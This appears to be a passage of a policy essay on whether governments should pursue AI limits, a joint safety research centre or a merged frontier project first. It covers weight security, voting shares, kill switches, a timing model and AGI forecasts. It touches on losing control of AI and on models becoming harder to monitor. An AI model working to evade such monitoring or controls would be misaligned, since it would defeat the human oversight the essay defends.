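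The bans on chemical and biological weapons offer contrasting models for a treaty on AI. The chemical weapons treaty itself created an inspectorate, which was ready when the treaty took effect. The drafters of the biological weapons treaty left inspection for later, and that treaty still has no inspection system.

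## When a joint project should take priority

Past agreements don't show that either limits or joint institutions normally come first, so governments have to choose the order that suits their circumstances. The cases do suggest seven conditions under which a joint project would deserve priority for money and attention. A merged frontier project needs all seven, but a safety research centre can do without several.

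| Condition | What would show that it holds? | Which projects need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Research is the bottleneck | Regulators or companies want to act but lack a test or method | All |
| Limits bind outsiders, or outsiders are far behind | A treaty in force, or a lead longer than the pause the project plans | Merged project |
| The leading states and companies take part | Pledges of staff, computing power or access to models | Merged project (a research centre needs only access) |
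| The project can secure its model weights | Skilled attackers try to steal them and fail | Merged project and catch-up laboratory |
| No single party controls the result | No government can release or seize the system alone | Merged project |
| The money and people would not otherwise have worked on limits | Budgets and careers with no link to work on limits | All |
| There is time to build it | A lead time that is short compared with the likely wait for dangerous AI | All |

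### How many of these held in late 2026?

Research was a bottleneck for some purposes. In November, Altman and Brockman proposed limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Their first threshold depends on monitoring, but they concede that models have become harder to monitor as they have improved.

Inspectors also lack methods. *AI 2040*, a scenario by the forecasters at AI Futures Project, recommends that the United States and China act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Friedman writes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the group admits in its own assessment that many of the necessary verification systems don't exist. Core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring has not started or is not on track.

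These gaps are a good reason to fund a research centre but a weak reason to build frontier models, since researchers could do much of this work on existing systems and chips. Some of OpenAI's difficulties can be solved without research. The company complains that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether its competitors follow comparable standards, and a legal duty to disclose those standards would solve that.

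No binding limit restrained outsiders, and they weren't far behind. The AI Futures Project puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at about seven months, using an index that combines many benchmarks. *An international project to develop AGI*, a proposal from the Oxford research organisation Forethought, argues that pauses of only a few months each could help a great deal. A project that included every leading American company might be able to pause for a few months, but not for the years that a hard research problem could take.

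The leading states had agreed only to talk. On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He also warned against illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing test methods is a plausible start for joint safety research, but it involves much less cooperation than sharing a laboratory. OpenAI wants a market in which many companies can succeed, which is hard to reconcile with merging them.

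Security was too weak for a merged project. Brundage's plan requires level 5 security, but the AI Futures Project judges that OpenAI and Anthropic have not reached level 3 because they are not yet secure against AI agents. Level 3 means protection against criminal gangs and disgruntled insiders. The AI Futures Project adds that model weights alone may be better protected.

Forethought suggests encrypting the weights and dividing them among the founding countries, for example by secret sharing. In the simplest version, the secret is the point where a straight line crosses an axis, and each holder gets a different point on the line. Any two holders can draw the line and find the secret, but one holder learns nothing. With more complicated curves, more holders must cooperate. This would protect stored weights well, but the project would have to reassemble them to run the model, and a thief could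 steal them then.

### Who would control the votes?

No merged project existed to test against the condition on control, but Forethought has drafted rules for one. It modelled them on Intelsat, the international consortium that ran communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity, and the other founders would together hold 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent would go to all countries in good standing, and later investors could buy the remaining 23 per cent.

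Votes would follow equity, so the United States, with 52 per cent, could take any ordinary decision alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes, so the United States could veto them.

The United States might get more than a veto. Companies could buy non-voting equity. If they bought the entire 23 per cent and the treaty counted only voting shares, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77, or 67.5 per cent, and could pass major decisions by itself. In Forethought's summary, major decisions also need the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, which would prevent this. The draft treaty text omits that rule, and negotiators would need to restore it.

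The design has physical safeguards too. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches in the data centres. Forethought admits that the United States might not accept the switches. It suggests a milder version in which each founding country owns some of the chips and can destroy its own.

A European laboratory best meets the condition on money and people, because its budget would come from research and industrial programmes. A merged project would meet it less easily, because the American and Chinese officials who would negotiate the project are largely the same people who would negotiate limits.

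### A simple model of the timing

Whether there is time to build a joint project depends on when it would be ready and when dangerous AI would arrive. Both dates are unknown, but a model with invented numbers can show how they interact. Suppose dangerous AI has the same chance of arriving each year until it does, and a 50% chance of arriving within M years. A project that takes L years to build then has a 2^(−L/M) chance of being ready in time.

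CERN took four years and nine months from proposal to convention, and the IAEA took three years and eight months, so 4.5 years is a reasonable value for L. The project would then have a 46 per cent chance of being ready in time if M is 4, and a 21 per cent chance if M is 2.

The next case adds a limit that takes A years to agree, where A is at most L, and then postpones the danger by D years. If the danger arrives before year A, the limit is too late to help. The project is therefore ready in time only if the danger was originally at least A years away and also at least L − D years away. The chance of this is 2^(−max(A, L − D)/M), where "max" means the larger of the two values.

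| L = 4.5 years | M = 2 | M = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 21% | 46% |
| Limit agreed after 3 years, delaying danger by 3 | 35% | 59% |
| Same limit agreed within 1.5 years | 59% | 77% |

A limit can therefore make a project much more likely to be ready in time, but only if governments agree on the limit quickly. If they take the full 4.5 years, the limit doesn't make the project any more likely to be ready.

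The formula also shows where extra effort would help. If A is larger than L − D, the limit is the bottleneck, and building the laboratory faster would not help. If L − D is larger, governments should speed up the laboratory or make the limit last longer. With these numbers, A and L − D are equal when A is 1.5 years.

This makes the distraction argument precise. Suppose M is 2 and governments could agree on the limit within 1.5 years, but work on the laboratory delays that agreement to three years. The chance that the laboratory is ready in time then falls from 59 to 35 per cent, even if the extra work lets it open after three years instead of 4.5. If work on the laboratory doesn't delay the limit, it doesn't reduce that chance.

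Britain's target of a ratified agreement in November 2027 would make A slightly less than a year. Such a target could slip badly, though, since the talks on autonomous weapons are now due to produce a text 15 years after they were first proposed.

The model leaves out a great deal:

- The yearly risk probably rises as AI improves, so the first few years may be safer than the model implies.
- A laboratory that has opened may still need years to find anything useful.
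- A project that builds frontier models could itself bring the danger closer.
- Companies or governments might break the limit, or better training methods might make it less effective.
- A serious incident could speed up both the limit and the project.
- A limit has value even if nobody ever builds a laboratory, because it gives everyone else more time too.

### What the forecasts imply

Forecasters disagree so widely that the model can produce almost any answer. The AI Futures Project forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. It estimates that progress is running at 70 to 90 per cent of the speed in *AI 2027*, its earlier scenario. At 75 per cent, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60 per cent in early 2028.

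Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, reaches a broadly similar result from the speed of coding. He estimates that AI already doubles the speed of software engineers at the leading companies, and that an automated coder would correspond to 20 times the normal speed. He thinks the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, so growing from 1 to 19 would take a little over four doublings, or 21 months. His starting point is uncertain. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, but thought its sample made that estimate too low. Starting from 1.2, the same calculation gives 33 months.

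The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey about a much more demanding milestone. To count as AGI in the survey, a system must outperform 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of their useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, experts expected it in 2050, while superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, expected it in 2047.

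The table treats each date as if it were the median for dangerous AI and has governments begin a 4.5-year project in December 2026.

| Forecast or scenario | What arrives | When | Chance the project is ready first |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, 75% of *AI 2027*'s speed | Automated coder | Mid-2027 | Under 1% |
| AI Futures Project, 60% of *AI 2027*'s speed | Automated coder | Early 2028 | About 7% |
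| *AI 2040*, without government action | Superintelligence | 2030 | About 41% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI | 2050 | About 88% |

These dates forecast when AI will reach certain capabilities, which may not be when it becomes dangerous. An automated coder could exist for some time before anyone lost control of AI, while a system might help design a biological weapon long before it could do every office job. The AI Futures Project assumes that companies go as fast as is technically feasible. That suits the model, in which M is the wait without a limit, but it leaves out any slowdown the companies choose.

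The expert panel may be underestimating how fast AI will improve. In a survey that began in April 2026, the median expert expected AI to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80 per cent success by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR put one model at 3.1 hours. This is a reason to doubt the panel's short-range forecasts, though we can infer little from it about 2050.

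The AI Futures Project's dates have also been unstable. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, only three months after the group published its model. In the timing model, that change would cut the chance for a 4.5-year project from roughly 42 to 24 per cent. During 2025, he and two colleagues had moved their AGI dates later, according to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026). *Shrinking AGI timelines*, 80,000 Hours' review of expert forecasts, concludes that none of them seems especially reliable.

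Governments therefore shouldn't choose an order that works only if one group is right. If the shorter forecasts are right, only measures that take a year or two can help. The longer forecasts leave plenty of time for a project, and whether it is a good idea then depends on the other six conditions.

### A narrower monopoly

Most plans for a merged project would give it control over all frontier training. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, by William MacAskill, argues that this would block helpful AI as well as dangerous AI. Differential development means influencing the order in which capabilities arrive so that helpful ones come first.

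MacAskill worries most about AI that can automate AI research, because it could make all later progress extremely fast. The project would have a monopoly only on training runs that exceed a set size and aim to automate AI research or chip design, or to produce other potentially catastrophic technologies. Companies could do other large runs if they accepted oversight and agreed not to pursue those aims. Governments could instead ban the dangerous systems without requiring permission for each run, an option he considers less restrictive but riskier.

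He expects enforcement to be feasible because so few companies can afford training runs that large. Officials could test a model at intervals during a run, or a company might have to employ supervisors from the project. A law wouldn't need to define every forbidden capability, just as a law against fraud doesn't list every possible fraud.

Governments would also pay for AI that helps people cope with rapid change, including systems for forecasting, policy analysis and finding agreements that benefit both sides. They could offer grants or prizes, promise to buy systems with certain abilities once they exist, or have the project build them.

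This would help with two of the conditions for a merger. Companies would have less to lose, since they could keep selling most kinds of AI, and countries outside the project would have less reason to race because they could use the helpful systems too.

But the two kinds of AI are already hard to tell apart. A reader of MacAskill's article asked how he would define a system that can meaningfully do AI research, and the question has become more urgent as coding tools have improved. A model that writes software for a bank can also write software for an AI laboratory. If Kokotajlo is right that AI has doubled engineers' speed at the leading companies, the rule might forbid improvements to some of their best products. MacAskill also recognises that others might modify a permitted model to give it forbidden abilities, but he thinks the benefits could be worth a little more danger.

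Forethought only tentatively supports the merged project. In its proposal for an AGI project, the author reports having grown more hesitant, partly because ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to solve alignment. The author is more confident that people should work out a good design now, in case an event suddenly changes political opinion. This is a reason to prepare a project, which people can do without starting to build it.

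### Safety research as an exception

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives joint safety research a better chance than a moratorium or a merged project. It identifies three dangers in a race between the United States and China: the United States might lose, the competition might cause a war, or both countries might lose control of AI.

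They doubt that China is racing now. They see less secrecy and fewer technology controls than in the nuclear arms race, and they attribute most talk of a race to Americans. But China may feel forced to compete if the United States acts as though a race has begun.

They are cautious about the alternatives. States might not accept the monitoring that a moratorium needs, and in the long run better algorithms would probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. An international monopoly would face some of the same obstacles as the Baruch Plan. But research on AI safety "might succeed even if other initiatives fail", since no country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. They suggest bringing Chinese experts into existing safety forums as an important first step.

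Countries can share solutions to alignment problems without a joint laboratory. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A country that solves an alignment problem today could likewise publish the solution, and others would have good reason to use it.

This is a convincing case for joint safety research, even if Segerie is right that limits matter more. But it doesn't make limits unnecessary. Rendall and colleagues themselves argue that a race would take time and resources away from safety research, make cooperation much harder and reward whoever was least careful. A research centre could produce a good safety method that companies ignored because it slowed them down.

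### Four possible orders

**Limits should come first.** Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, wants governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot. *AI 2040* also depends on early government action. The delay in that scenario lasts ten years, far longer than it would take to build a laboratory, so the result of the timing model depends only on how soon the limit starts.

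Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their halt would give up the American lead in AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk leaking sensitive information to inspectors. The more immediate problem is that a limit may come too late if it needs extensive preparation before it can start. According to Friedman, *AI 2040* calls for declarations and hardware changes covering about 99 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Friedman objects that each government would also have to trust the other not to use inspections for spying.

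An article in Lawfare proposes OpenSeek, a joint laboratory into which the American and Chinese governments would put their AI investments. It would train one base model and adapt it into separate versions for the two countries. Building a joint project before agreeing on limits makes the most sense if dangerous AI is decades away and limits are politically impossible. But this order assumes governments will join a merged project, which they have not done, and governments willing to put their AI investments into one laboratory could probably agree on some limits too.

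A reader commenting on the announcement of *AI 2040* argued that the US government might take over the AI companies, citing the Defense Production Act and past nationalisations as precedents. That could merge the companies quickly, but it would put one government in control of the result.

Some proposals combine a joint project with limits on AI development. Under Forethought's draft treaty, members could train models with more than 10²⁷ FLOP only with the project's approval and oversight. Countries outside the project that respected the limit would get a share of the profits. Belfield's plan similarly links the project and limits through access to chips. This gives countries a reason to accept limits, but negotiators would have to settle equity, votes and data centres before anything took effect. If the whole package took as long as the project, the limit would come too late to improve the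 project's chance of being ready in time.

Governments could avoid that by agreeing on the limit separately. Forethought also proposes a global convention on very rapid AI progress. It thinks the convention would make an international project more likely and would be worth having even without one.

**Limits now, with cheap preparation for a project.** This order best suits conditions in late 2026. Governments would put most of their diplomatic effort into limits they can already check, while researchers worked on what both a treaty and a laboratory would need. *Verification for International AI Governance* finds that early research and changes in state policy can make later agreements cheaper and ease worries about security. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends that such a project include a dedicated team for verification technology, but governments could fund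 that team before the project exists.

In the timing model, with M at 2 and D at 3, preparation that cut the laboratory's lead time from 4.5 to 3.5 years would raise its chance of being ready in time from 59 to 71 per cent if governments could agree on a limit in one year. If the limit would take three years, a faster laboratory wouldn't help, but verification research that brought the agreement forward by a year would raise the chance from 35 to 50 per cent. Researchers should therefore start with verification, then work on secure data centres and voting rules.

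Preparation could grow into a full project because each stage creates jobs and supporters. Governments could guard against this by deciding in advance what has to happen before they pay for construction. A safety research centre would need only access to models and a modest budget, so it could open while governments negotiated. A merged project should wait until a limit binds its main competitors, the leading companies have pledged their computing power, and expert attackers have tried and failed to steal a model from its data centres.
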